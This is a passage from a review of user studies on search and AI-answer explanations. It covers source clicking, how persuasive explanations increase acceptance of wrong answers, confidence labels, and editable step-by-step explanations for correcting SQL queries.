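| Learning about a topic | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Advice or instructions | 0 | 5 | 7 |
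| Finding a product or service | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| A list of useful websites | 1 | 6 | 5 |

These ratings measure what people expected to find helpful, not what helped them. Two participants still struggled with the idea of a search explanation after seeing examples, so the exact numbers mean little, but the first row clearly differs from the others.

The interviews suggest that whether people want an explanation can depend more on the stakes than on the kind of search. One participant would want to know why a page about blood pressure appeared, but wouldn't care how the search engine chose a cake recipe, although both are searches for advice. Others wanted explanations when they were going to visit a place or buy a product.

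Many of the 12 participants found Google's explanations too obvious or too broad. For example, one reason Google gave for a result was that it suited the user's region, the United States, but knowing this doesn't help anyone decide whether to trust the page. All 12 liked Bing's previews, which don't explain the ranking.

### How often people look at sources

Few people open the sources behind an AI answer. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing data from 900 US adults, who clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. Clicks don't measure how many people noticed the sources, because a reader may see the name of a familiar website and not feel the need to click.

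In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) recorded pointer movements as well as clicks while 394 people used a search assistant to write a short essay on a debated topic, such as universal health care. One group saw no sources. The other four groups each saw the same source details in a different place: in a list that opened with a button, on a card that appeared when the pointer was over a citation, in a list below each answer, or in a sidebar next to the text.

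People moved the pointer over source cards an average of 27 times with the list below the answer and 24 times with the sidebar, but only four or five times when the details were hidden at first. Some of these movements may have been accidental, since a card that is always visible is more likely to be in the pointer's path. In every group, people clicked less than once on average. They clicked least with the pop-up cards, perhaps because they had already learned enough from the cards.

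The sources hardly changed what people thought of the assistant. He and Liu ran 24 tests comparing the displays with the group without sources on ratings such as credibility and usefulness, and 24 more on whether those differences depended on the number of citations. Four of the 48 results were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce two or three. Participants rated how much they had learned about the topic, but He and Liu did not test their knowledge.

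The placement of sources may matter more when people have to use them. A further experiment in *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested the same four displays on 372 participants, who had to watch a tutorial and cite at least four sources in their essays. As the number of citations in the answers grew, people with the sidebar got higher scores from an automated system for critical thinking and for combining evidence than people with the other displays. This is encouraging for students or analysts who must cite their evidence, but it doesn't show what people do when they are free to ignore the sources.

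### Do explanations make searching faster?

*Search Result Explanations Improve Efficiency and Trust* (Ramos and Eickhoff, 2020) reports the best-known experiment on explained rankings. Ramos and Eickhoff built a search engine for aerospace engineering papers and asked crowd workers to research the structural problems of high-speed aircraft, then take a quiz. There were three groups of 50 people. The first saw only the papers' titles, the second saw titles and abstracts, and the third also saw coloured bars showing how many points each query word had added to a paper's score. The bars accurately showed how the engine scored papers, because it used BM25, which adds up points for each query word.

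| | Titles | Titles and abstracts | Titles, abstracts and bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 85.9 s | 70.7 s | 67.6 s |
| Average rating (out of 5) | 3.25 | 3.09 | 3.79 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 9.30 | 10.42 | 7.42 |

People clearly liked the bars, but the gain in speed was small. The third group was 18.3 seconds faster than the first, but the second group, which had no bars, was 15.2 seconds faster than the first. The bars can therefore account for only about three seconds, or 4% of the second group's time. The groups did equally well on the quiz.

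The evidence on trust is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. People with the bars were not significantly more likely than either of the other groups to agree that the results accurately represented the truth. They agreed more than the second group that the ranking reflected how trustworthy the results were, but BM25 only counts words and doesn't measure trustworthiness. The bars, though all correct, may therefore have strengthened a false belief about the ranking.

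### A scale for explainability

*Evaluating Search System Explainability with Psychometrics and Crowdsourcing* (Chen and Eickhoff, 2024) turned ratings of this kind into a standard scale. The researchers found 26 aspects of explainability in the literature and wrote two statements about each. Each crowd worker looked at one of three mock search pages and rated how much they agreed with the statements about it. The researchers applied factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer similarly, to the 459 valid sets of answers. This left seven statements about a system's usefulness and 12 about obstacles to understanding it. A system's score is a weighted sum of the answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

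To test the scale, they had 100 people use a working search engine either with bars like Ramos and Eickhoff's or without them. The version with bars scored 0.67 and the plain version 0.44, so the scale can distinguish between the two.

The bars did not shorten the task in this experiment. People with bars took 12.0 minutes on average, compared with 11.4 for people without them. Those with bars ran more queries (3.5 compared with 2.5) and spent less time on each. Chen and Eickhoff describe this as greater efficiency per query, but most searchers care about how long the whole task takes.

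Every statement on the scale measures an opinion. One, "I would use this search engine in my everyday life", measures liking. Another, about being unable to "recreate the orderings myself", measures felt understanding, since respondents did not have to try recreating them. When Chen and Eickhoff collected the answers that produced the scale, the bars on the mock page showed hypothetical scores, so anyone who felt that the bars explained the ranking was mistaken. A high score therefore shows that people find a system understandable, but they may still be wrong about how it works.

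Wording may also partly explain the division into usefulness and obstacles. All seven statements about usefulness are positive and all 12 about obstacles are negative, and people may answer negative statements differently whatever the topic.

### Feeling helped and predicting correctly

Researchers can test understanding by asking people to predict what a system will do. Draws, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2023) did this in *Explainable Cross-Topic Stance Detection for Search Results*, using models that label a web page as against, neutral towards or in favour of a debated idea, such as school uniforms. Such labels could help people notice when their search results favour one side. The explanations showed the words that had most influenced the label, either highlighted in the search result or listed in a bar chart.

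All 291 participants saw the same 20 search results and predicted the model's label for each. The model had labelled half of them incorrectly, so someone who ignored the explanations and judged every page correctly would have matched the model 50% of the time. Each participant saw either explanations from one of eight combinations of model and explanation method, or words chosen at random.

Of the participants, 74% agreed at least somewhat that the explanations had helped them understand the model's decisions. On average, however, they predicted only 54% of the labels correctly. The type of explanation made a large difference:

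- With the five best types, the average was between 58% and 68%.
- With random words, it was 45%.
- With the other three types, it was between 37% and 42%, which was not significantly different from random words.

The five best types included LIME, which EXS also uses. Highlighted words and bar charts worked equally well.

Draws and colleagues found no evidence that people rated the good explanations as more helpful than the random ones. People who predicted better tended to find the explanations more helpful, but the correlation was only 0.20, so differences in prediction accounted for about 4% of the variation in how helpful people found them. A company that only asked users whether an explanation had helped could easily keep a useless one.

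Every group in the experiment saw explanations, so the results can't show that even the best ones were better than none. Random highlights may have misled people and made the real explanations look better by comparison.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) included a comparison group that saw no explanation, although it studied recommendations, not search. The system combined several people's preferences into one suggestion for all of them. Other participants saw the suggestion explained in text or in text with a graph. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's tested understanding of how the system had combined the preferences, or how well they felt they understood it.

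In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot answered questions about data with citations, with code or with no explanation. People reported understanding the system better with citations than with code or no explanation. They also rated the answers as more accurate and reliable with either kind of explanation than without one. These results are all participants' ratings, so they don't show whether people who felt they understood the chatbot better could also predict its answers better.

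### Stance labels and what people click

Explanations could also change what people read without improving their understanding. Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, recruited 203 people with strong views on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms, and had them search for information on that topic. One group saw ordinary results, another saw results with stance labels, and a third saw the labels with the words that influenced them highlighted. About half the participants got results that favoured the side they opposed, and the rest got balanced results.

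The researchers measured how evenly each person's clicks were spread over the three stances:

diversity = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the shares of clicks on pages that were against, neutral and in favour, and a stance with no clicks adds nothing. Someone who clicked one neutral page and three in favour would have a diversity of −(0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75) ≈ 0.56. Diversity ranges from 0, when all clicks are on one stance, to about 1.10, when they are split evenly among the three.

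On the balanced pages, average diversity was 0.24 with ordinary results, 0.55 with labels, and 0.63 with labels and explanations. On the pages that favoured one side, it rose from about 0.52 with ordinary results to 0.64 with labels and explanations. The labels seem to account for most of the increase, because the difference between labels alone and labels with explanations could be due to chance (p = 0.72).

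More diverse clicks are not necessarily an improvement. The top four results on the balanced page were all neutral, and people without labels mostly clicked neutral results. With labels, people clicked more pages that took a side. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable which pattern is better. They used only pages that the model had labelled correctly, so participants never saw a wrong label, whereas users of a real system would.

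The researchers found no systematic change of opinion, and neither labels nor explanations had a detectable effect. In every condition, people's views moved an average of 1.1 to 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, counting moves in either direction. This is unsurprising, since the participants had strong opinions and the search had no consequences for them. The study did not test whether they understood how the model chose its labels or why the pages were in that order.

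### Why so few people use explanations

This evidence could mean that people mostly don't need search explanations. Ten of the 12 participants in Juneja and colleagues' study saw no use for them when a question had one clear answer, and some said they never doubted the results of everyday searches. When the results were irrelevant, participants usually reworded the query. This takes a few seconds and often works, so reading an explanation first would waste time.

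The other interpretation is that explanations come at the wrong time and answer the wrong question. Participants in Juneja and colleagues' study wondered about unfamiliar websites, sponsored links at the top of the page, and why one basketball player came before another. Google's explanations, which people had to find in a hidden menu, did little to answer these questions. Unlike a note about the user's region, a short note that nobody can pay for a position in the ordinary results would correct a common mistake.

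Timing probably matters too. PhotoScout showed a one-sentence explanation with every set of results, even when nothing was unusual, and only 2 of its 25 users found them useful. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), which did not study search, found that people's attention to an explanation depended on how surprising the AI's suggestion was.

People may also care more about what to do next than about how the system works. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* describes an experiment by Brachman and colleagues with two kinds of explanation. The first described how a system handled requests, and the second described how other users had worded successful ones. People who read about other users edited their requests more and completed more tasks, but neither explanation much improved people's understanding of the system.

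The first reading fits quick factual searches well, and the second is more convincing for medical questions, purchases and research. But none of these studies compared an explanation that appears after a surprising result with one that is always there, so they don't show whether better timing would help. Greater visibility alone does not seem to be enough, since He and Liu's participants rarely clicked even sources that were always on the screen.

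Relying on users to open an explanation when a result surprises them also has a serious drawback, because some of the most important explanations concern results that look normal. Someone who gets a plausible average film price has no reason to open an explanation of how the system calculated it. When the system makes a choice like this without telling the user, it has to put the explanation in the answer itself.

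## Do explanations help people recognise wrong results?

A useful explanation makes people more likely to accept correct results and reject wrong ones. Researchers call this behaviour appropriate reliance. Trust is an attitude towards the system, and it can rise whether or not the results are correct.

Suppose a search assistant gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right and 30 are wrong. A user might respond to them like this:

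| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 56 of 70 | 12 of 30 | 68 | 56 + 18 = 74 |
| Persuasive explanation | 63 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 87 | 63 + 6 = 69 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 56 of 70 | 3 of 30 | 59 | 56 + 27 = 83 |

The persuasive explanation makes the user accept more answers but decide worse, while the explanation that exposes errors has the opposite effects. To detect this difference, a study must show users some wrong results, record responses to right and wrong results separately, and include a comparison group that does not get the explanation. A study that measured only how much people trusted the assistant would probably favour the persuasive explanation.

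### Reasons that make every answer more convincing

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) met all of these conditions. In the study, 308 US adults answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from an invented language model called Theta. Theta was right half the time, but participants did not know this. Some responses contained only an answer, and others added an explanation, three links to sources, or both. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

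| Theta's response | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% |
| With sources | 73% | 68% |
| With both | 80% | 77% |

Explanations increased participants' agreement with both right and wrong answers. The researchers had chosen each answer in advance and prompted ChatGPT to argue for it, so the explanations could be plausible but could not describe how Theta had reached an answer. In an earlier part of the study, many of the 16 participants took ChatGPT's supporting details as a more or less faithful account of how it had reached its answer.

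*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger harm. A language model extracted 15 details, such as a study's location or main finding, from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers then replaced some with plausible errors so that about 30% were wrong. The 162 participants judged each detail with one of three aids: the full article, the three paragraphs that best matched the detail, or a language model's explanation.

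| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 s | 33.0 s | 25.4 s |
| Details accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |

The differences in correct judgements could be due to chance (p = 0.08), so the explanations may look harmless. But this average conceals a large difference in how people treated the errors. If exactly 30% of the details were wrong, the share of wrong details that people accepted follows from the other two figures:

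wrong details accepted = (details accepted − correct judgements + 0.3) / 0.6

With the model's explanation, people accepted about 60% of the wrong details ((0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6), compared with about 26% with the full article and 19% with the paragraphs. They also accepted about 98% of the right details, compared with 91% and 84%, so their overall accuracy hardly fell.

The explanations in this experiment were especially likely to mislead. The researchers prompted the model to justify each detail, although it sometimes objected to a wrong one. Participants, however, had read that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it seemed correct, so they had good reason to treat an argument for the answer as the result of a check.

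Participants shown explanations rated their trust in the AI that had extracted the details at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 and 4.3 in the other groups. Participants did not trust the explanations themselves more than the articles or the paragraphs. A persuasive explanation can therefore increase trust in a system that did not write it.

### Reasons that make errors quicker to find

The three paragraphs had the opposite effect on errors because readers had to judge the details themselves. People rejected too many right details, possibly because three paragraphs did not always contain enough to confirm a list or a summary. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with the model's explanation. For short facts, such as where a study took place, the type of aid made no detectable difference to accuracy. Compared with the full article,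 the three paragraphs reduced the time people needed by 28% without a significant loss of accuracy.

Irons and colleagues excluded responses from people who appeared not to have looked at the aid. Their results therefore show what happens when people read the evidence, but not how many would read it in everyday use.

An explanation can also expose an error by contradicting itself. One of Theta's wrong responses stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share about half. When a wrong answer came with a contradictory explanation, 70% of participants agreed with the answer, compared with 83% when the explanation was consistent.

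This benefit is modest. Participants agreed with 73% of wrong answers that had no explanation, so the contradictions did little more than cancel the harm that explanations usually caused. Most people still accepted an answer even when its explanation disproved it. Only three explanations contained contradictions, and their questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

People noticed errors far more reliably when software pointed them out. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* includes an experiment in which 90 people rated ten statements about online shopping data for accuracy, on a scale from −3 to 3. Four of the statements were wrong. One gave 45% as the figure for shoppers aged 45 to 70, but the analysis had left out the age filter, so the figure covered all ages. One group saw only the statements, another saw the code behind them, and a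 third saw the steps of the analysis with any inconsistency highlighted in red.

| | Right statements | Wrong statements |
|---|---|---|
| Statements only | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| With code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| With steps and red highlighting | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The highlighting produced the best ratings in both columns, but it also showed participants whether the statements were correct. The researchers had prepared it, and it was always accurate. The experiment therefore shows that people follow an accurate checker, but not how they would respond to one that missed errors or flagged correct statements.

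The result for code is less dramatic, but it is better evidence that an explanation can help people find errors themselves, because nothing in the code marked a statement as wrong. More than half of that group were beginners at programming or had never programmed, although the comments in the code and the printed results probably helped them.

The group with highlighting also rated the chatbot less reliable overall (0.77) than the group with code (1.80). Lower trust was reasonable because four of the ten statements were wrong. Explanations raised the ratings in the paper's other experiment, but every statement in it was right, so it could not test whether people would notice an error.

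### Sources that few people open

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants agreed more with right answers and less with wrong ones when the answers came with sources. This effect depended partly on people opening the links. They opened at least one source for 26% of the answers that had any. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened at least one every time.

When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source still gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but did not open them. They also took about twice as long over each question. Participants chose whether to click, so some of the difference may be because more careful people opened sources. The links were real and mostly led to accurate, relevant pages, which real systems do not always provide.

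People check few references even when their task is to judge accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, had 12 students evaluate answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references had the highest click rate, at about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for systems with poor references. The sample is too small to compare the systems reliably.

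If people do not open the links, a bad source can be as reassuring as a good one. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this with 4,927 people, a sample designed to represent US adults. Each participant rated answers to nine questions, such as whether gun control reduces crime. The answers came from Google's AI search, and the groups saw the same text with different additions. The effects on trust, measured on a seven-point scale, were:

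- Links to references raised trust by 0.09 points.
- A general explanation of how Google's AI search works, with its pros and cons, had no detectable effect (−0.01).
- Coloured highlighting of uncertain passages lowered trust by 0.16 points.

For some answers, the researchers replaced one of the links with a broken or irrelevant one. Trust in these answers was only 0.02 points lower than in answers with valid links, a difference that could be due to chance. People spent the most time on the page for their first answer, but even those who got a bad link in it did not trust it detectably less.

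The effect of references is small, and a sample this large can detect very small differences. Li and Aral counted all clicks on a page, including those on the rating scales, and did not measure how many people opened a source. They found 0.33 more clicks per answer when there were references. If all the extra clicks were on links, people opened about one link for every three answers.

The experiment mostly measured trust and did not compare right answers with wrong ones. However, one of Google's original answers was partly wrong. The question was about government policy to fight inflation, but the answer included measures against deflation, such as higher spending and lower taxes, and cited an article about fighting deflation. The reference could have alerted readers to the mistake, but references significantly raised trust on this question.

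### Choosing between a better and a clearer answer

In the studies so far, participants judged one answer at a time. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) instead showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers and asked which they trusted more. The better answer drew on relevant passages that covered the question well, while the worse one covered only part of the topic or came from the model's training alone. Participants then saw the same pair again with one of three kinds of explanation: supporting passages, links from each statement to a source, or a note on what the answer left out.

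Participants trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 comparisons without explanations and in 165 with them. In the other comparisons, they preferred the worse answer or trusted both equally. Their comments show that they often preferred a worse answer because it was clearer, gave specific examples or offered practical advice, and that some found broad coverage distracting when the question was narrow.

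The explanations were all true, and some were blunt. One stated that the worse answer had "no traceable origin". Even so, in 45% of comparisons, participants did not favour the better answer. Some had sensible reasons. Several saw little value in sources for questions of opinion, such as the best Marvel film, but valued them for factual and technical questions, where they wanted to verify a number. This distinction comes from written comments, not from a measured comparison between types of question.

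The improvement from 84 to 165 probably overstates the benefit. Participants judged each pair twice in a row, and the new information made it fairly obvious which answer the researchers considered better. Six people also supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons. The worse answers were not necessarily wrong, because a model can answer correctly from its training. The study therefore measures a preference for well-supported answers more than the ability to reject errors.

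### Statements of confidence

A system could warn people directly by stating how confident it is. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight people who use AI regularly and found that they understood "confidence" in different ways. Some took a percentage as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, and said "So I wouldn't need to do that". This person would leave a wrong answer unchecked if the system labelled it as high confidence.

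The researchers then showed 5,151 people right or wrong answers about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with various confidence labels, with sources or with neither. The labels and sources slightly changed how people saw the chatbot, but these effects disappeared once people learned whether the answer was right. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label. The experiment measured impressions, so it does not show whether any label led to better decisions.

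Warnings can also be too general. In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting only the uncertain passages lowered trust by 0.34 points more than highlighting both uncertain and well-supported ones. Lower trust is an improvement only if readers lose trust specifically in the passages that are wrong, and the experiment did not test whether they did.

### Looking for a detector's weaknesses

People who build or test an image search system also need to find out when its detector fails. Stanescu, Mohr and colleagues (2026) built an augmented-reality tool for this in *Seeing through the Eyes of AI*. As the wearer looks around a room, a headset draws red points over their view of it, marking whatever makes the detector respond to a chosen object, such as a can of beans.

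In one scenario, the detector made mistakes with beans and salt in a pantry. The red points also appeared on a can of dog food, and one participant noticed that they were on its label, which resembled the label on the beans. Another saw points on every round object while checking for salt and concluded that the detector relied mainly on size and shape. This was a guess, because the points show where the detector responded, not why, but the participant could test it immediately by moving an object or looking from another angle.

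In a first study, six people with AI experience tried the tool. In a second, 16 others used both the headset tool and recorded images with similar heatmaps. Thirteen preferred the headset tool, although it took more effort (a workload score of 8.0, versus 6.2 for the images). Trust in the detector did not differ significantly. Some participants trusted it more because they understood its limits, but one said the tool "made me trust less because I discovered more problems".

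Both reactions can be reasonable, but an average trust score doesn't show whether people's trust or distrust was justified. Stanescu and colleagues did not count how many weaknesses people found with each tool or test whether they could predict the detector's next mistake. Everyone also had heatmaps in both conditions. The studies therefore show that experts like to inspect a detector this way, but not that it helps them recognise more errors.

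Most of the six people in the first study did not want a language model to add written explanations. They worried about clutter and invented reasons. One doubted that explanations from a model given only the image would agree with the heatmap. Relevance explanations have the same weakness when the model that writes them has no access to the ranker.

### When the system is usually right

There is a good argument for persuasive explanations when most of a system's answers are right, because people then lose more by rejecting right answers than they gain by catching the few wrong ones. Kim and colleagues make a version of this point. In their study, people answered most accurately with sources alone when Theta was wrong, but with sources and an explanation when it was right. Going by their averages, adding the explanation would lead to more correct answers overall if Theta were right more than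 about 57% of the time.

The figures from Irons and colleagues support the same conclusion. When 70% of the details were right, people judged them slightly better with the three paragraphs than with the model's explanation. If people accepted right and wrong details at the same rates as before when 90% were right, they would judge about 92% correctly with the explanation and 84% with the paragraphs. The two aids would work equally well if about 74% of the details were right.

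But this counts every mistake as equally serious. If 90% of the details are right, then out of every 100, people with the explanation would reject about 2 right ones and accept 6 wrong ones, while people with the paragraphs would reject about 14 right ones and accept 2 wrong ones. The explanation is the better aid for someone choosing a film. But if accepting an error does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right answer, as it easily could in a medical review, the total harm is about 61 units with the explanation and 34 with the paragraphs.

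## Can people correct a search system through its explanations?

Someone who has noticed a wrong result still has to get the right one. A correction takes four steps:

1. **Finding the error:** the user notices that the result is wrong.
2. **Locating the cause:** the user identifies which part of the search went wrong.
3. **Stating the fix:** the user expresses what the system should have done, in a form it accepts.
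4. **Applying the fix:** the system changes the search in the way the user meant.

### How each step can fail on one query

The SQLucid paper includes an example of a wrong query. A social scientist asks a flight database which airport has the most flights to the most popular destination "in the first quarter of ...". The system's query first finds the most common destination among January flights, then finds the airport with the most flights to that destination. The system has misread "first quarter" as January and ignored the year.

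- **Finding the error:** The result is one airport name, which looks plausible, so she could simply accept it.
- **Locating the cause:** She checks an unfamiliar column and the merging of two tables, which are both fine, before she notices "January" in the explanation. The missing year is harder to spot because no step mentions it.
- **Stating the fix:** She changes "January" to "between January and March" and adds a step for 2022. If she had written "first quarter" again, the system might have misread it again. Users also need to know how the database records things. When SQLucid's first author tried to find French citizens, he entered "French", but the database had "France".
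- **Applying the fix:** The system can misread a correct edit. In a test of STEPS, an edited step asked for categories whose total cost exceeded 1,000, and the system applied the limit to individual records. A category with three treatments at 400 each has a total of 1,200, but it would disappear because no single treatment costs more than 1,000.

In the paper, the social scientist is convinced that the corrected result is what she needs, but her edits put the dates only in the first part of the query. The second part still counts flights from every period, so the airport it returns may not be the one with the most flights in early 2022.

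In *XNLI*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how often people got through these steps without explanations. Nine data analysts explored a movie dataset with a tool that draws charts from typed requests. The researchers then reviewed the results with them and identified 80 that did not match what the analysts had wanted.

| What went wrong | Results | Cause located | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
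| The tool missed a data column | 17 | 12 | 9 |
| It used the wrong column | 14 | 5 | 5 |
| It missed an operation, such as a filter | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| It used the wrong operation | 15 | 9 | 4 |
| The operation had unsuitable settings | 12 | 5 | 4 |
| It drew the wrong kind of chart | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| All | 80 | 48 | 30 |

An explanation can help when the tool uses the wrong column, but the analysts struggled mainly to locate the cause of these errors. In one case, the tool treated "high" as a word in a movie's title and dropped every movie whose title didn't contain it. The analysts located only 5 of the 14 errors of this kind, but corrected all 5. When the tool missed an operation, they located 6 of 9 errors but corrected only one, partly because the tool did not support some operations at all, which an explanation can't change.

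### Ways to make a correction

| Method | What the user does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the request | Tries different words | The system may misread the new request or change parts that were right |
| Editing the explanation | Rewrites the wrong step | The system may misread the edit |
| Choosing an interpretation | Selects the intended meaning from a list | The list may not include it |
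| Labelling examples | Marks results as right or wrong | Several different rules may fit the same examples |
| Correcting a detector | Marks what it got wrong in an image | The correction may not carry over to other images |

Rewording a request is the most familiar way to correct a search system and requires no explanation from it, but people have to guess what went wrong. In the main XNLI study, one person using a version without explanations repeatedly changed a filter's range to see how the chart responded, but still could not tell whether the filter worked. Others removed words from their requests to find the one causing the problem.

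### Repair tools and editing SQL by hand

The least encouraging evidence comes from Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*. They gave 26 people wrong SQL queries written by language models and had them make corrections in four ways. One was to edit the SQL directly. The others offered a repair tool as well:

- DIY explains the query in steps, shows results for a small sample of the data, and has menus for replacing names and values.
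- SQLVis draws the query as a diagram.
- MISP asks the user questions about parts of the query that may be wrong.

| Method | Queries corrected | Average time when correct |
|---|---|---|
| Editing SQL only | 55% | 110 s |
| DIY | 56% | 111 s |
| SQLVis | 60% | 116 s |
| MISP | 53% | 129 s |

None of the differences in this table is statistically significant. On easy queries, editing the SQL took 32 seconds, significantly less than the 56 to 96 seconds it took with the tools.

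Participants still liked the step-by-step explanations. Half of them ranked DIY the most useful method, and most thought it helped them identify errors. But half said it did not help them repair errors, because its menus could only replace one item with another. If a query needed an extra condition, they had to write it in SQL. MISP sometimes applied fixes incorrectly. When one participant asked it to change a column in one part of the query, it changed a column in another part too.

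The tools may still have an effect. Each method was used on roughly 140 queries, and a sample of that size could easily miss a difference of ten percentage points.

### Explanations that people can edit

STEPS and SQLucid let people rewrite, add or delete any step of the explanation. STEPS, as Tian and colleagues describe it, then updates the query as follows:

1. It compares the old and new text of the step to find what changed.
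2. If the user only replaced a name or value, or added or removed a column, fixed rules make the same change in the SQL.
3. For any other edit, a neural network writes a new clause from the edited step.
4. STEPS puts the clause into the query and resolves conflicts. For example, if there are two sorting clauses, it keeps only the first.

The last rule could discard a sorting step that the user had just added. But STEPS generates a new explanation from the new query, so a user who reads it can see that the step is missing.

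In the STEPS study, 24 people had ten minutes to complete eight tasks with each of three tools. They answered an average of 5.7 tasks correctly with STEPS, 3.5 with DIY and 1.7 with MISP. The SQLucid study used the same design with 30 participants, half of whom had never used SQL. The table shows the share of completed tasks that were correct.

| Study | MISP | DIY | Tool with editable steps |
|---|---|---|---|
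| STEPS | 57% | 68% | 86% |
| SQLucid | 56% | 67% | 85% |

SQLucid extends STEPS by highlighting the part of the database that each step refers to and showing the intermediate table that the step produces. It did not score higher than STEPS had, although the two studies had different participants.

Tian and colleagues also tested SQLucid's features directly with eight people.

| Version of SQLucid | Tasks completed (of 8) | Completed tasks that were correct |
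|---|---|---|
| Text explanation only | 4.9 | 81.6% |
| With highlighting | 5.5 | 83.1% |
| With intermediate tables | 5.9 | 83.5% |
| With both | 6.4 | 84.3% |

The features helped people complete more tasks in the time available, but made little difference to accuracy. The group completed about 40 to 50 tasks with each version, so a difference of 2.7 percentage points is about one task. People could edit the steps in every version, so this test does not show how much editing contributed.

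The SQLucid paper also states that accuracy rises from 49% without interaction to 89% with SQLucid. The 89% comes from the first author, who knew the tool well and worked through 100 tasks alone, counting a task as complete only once the result was correct. Tian and colleagues describe the 89% as an upper bound. They give the 49% in the paper's introduction without explaining how they measured it.

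The paper reports that ordinary users improved from 48% correct on their first queries to 85% correct on the answers they submitted. The 85% excludes tasks they skipped or did not reach. Across all eight tasks, they answered about 5.6 correctly, or 70%. Their confidence was very high, at 6.4 out of 7, although 15% of their submitted answers were wrong.

### Do tasks, users or tools explain the difference?

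These results conflict less than they seem to. Ning and colleagues found that DIY and MISP were no better than editing SQL by hand. The STEPS and SQLucid studies found that editable explanations were better than DIY and MISP, but did not compare editable explanations with editing SQL by hand.

The tasks differed in an important way. Every query in Ning and colleagues' study was wrong at the start, so someone who accepted them all would have scored zero. In the SQLucid study, about half the first queries were right, so accepting them all would have scored about 50%. A rough estimate of how many wrong queries people repaired makes the results easier to compare:

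share repaired = (correct at the end − correct at the start) / (100% − correct at the start)

For SQLucid, this is (85 − 48) / (100 − 48) = 37/52, or about 71%.

| Tool | SQLucid study (estimate) | Ning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| MISP | 10% | 53% |
| DIY | 37% | 56% |
| SQLucid | 71% | Not tested |

The estimates assume that nobody spoiled a correct query, and they are probably too high because the final scores leave out unfinished tasks. Even so, people seem to have repaired far more queries with DIY and MISP in Ning and colleagues' study than in the SQLucid study, probably because they could also edit the SQL by hand instead of having to work through the tool. Ning and colleagues also left out the hardest class of queries and gave people more time per task.

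Differences between users explain less. Ning and colleagues had a larger share of SQL experts, 7 of 26 compared with 5 of 30 in the SQLucid study. But in the SQLucid study, people who had never used SQL answered 5.4 tasks correctly on average and experts answered 5.9, a difference that could be due to chance. Expertise may also have affected Ning and colleagues' comparison of DIY with SQL editing. Experts ignored DIY in about half the tasks that offered it, while novices ignored it in 14%. The researchers counted these tasks as SQL editing, which probably added many expert attempts to that group and raised its score.

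A simulation in the STEPS paper provides the best evidence that the choice of tool matters. The simulated user knew the correct query, found every error and stated every fix as well as the tool allowed. The model alone got 57.6% of queries right, and this user's corrections raised that to 64.4% with MISP, 64.7% with DIY and 97.9% with STEPS. Even a perfect user could therefore repair only about a sixth of the wrong queries with DIY's menus. The simulated user could repair nearly all of them with STEPS, so real users' lower score of 86% suggests that they missed errors or described the fixes badly.

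Editable explanations seem to help people who must make corrections without writing SQL. The evidence does not show whether they also help people who can edit the SQL themselves.

### When users can read the query

People who know SQL can still miss an error. In *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025) had 20 people with SQL experience answer 12 questions from BIRD. Ten wrote the SQL by hand, and ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o, now an old model, wrote queries they could read and edit.

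The group with the tool took 31% less time per question but got 46% right, compared with 64% for those who wrote their own SQL. The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 percentage points without one session in which the tool kept timing out. The two groups produced about the same number of correct answers per hour, 4.6 with the tool and 4.2 without it.

More than half of the wrong answers in each group came from queries that ran normally and returned a plausible result. One question was how many authors are named Adam. Four of the ten people with the tool submitted a query that matched "Adam" anywhere in a name. The query also counted Douglas Adams and others with that surname, and returned 39 instead of 21.

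The query was on the screen, and the users could read SQL. A plain description such as "count authors whose name contains 'Adam' anywhere" might have made the mistake easier to notice, but the study did not test one. The researchers also analysed what 11 participants said while working and found that expressions of satisfaction did not reliably indicate a correct answer in either group.

### Explanations with controls

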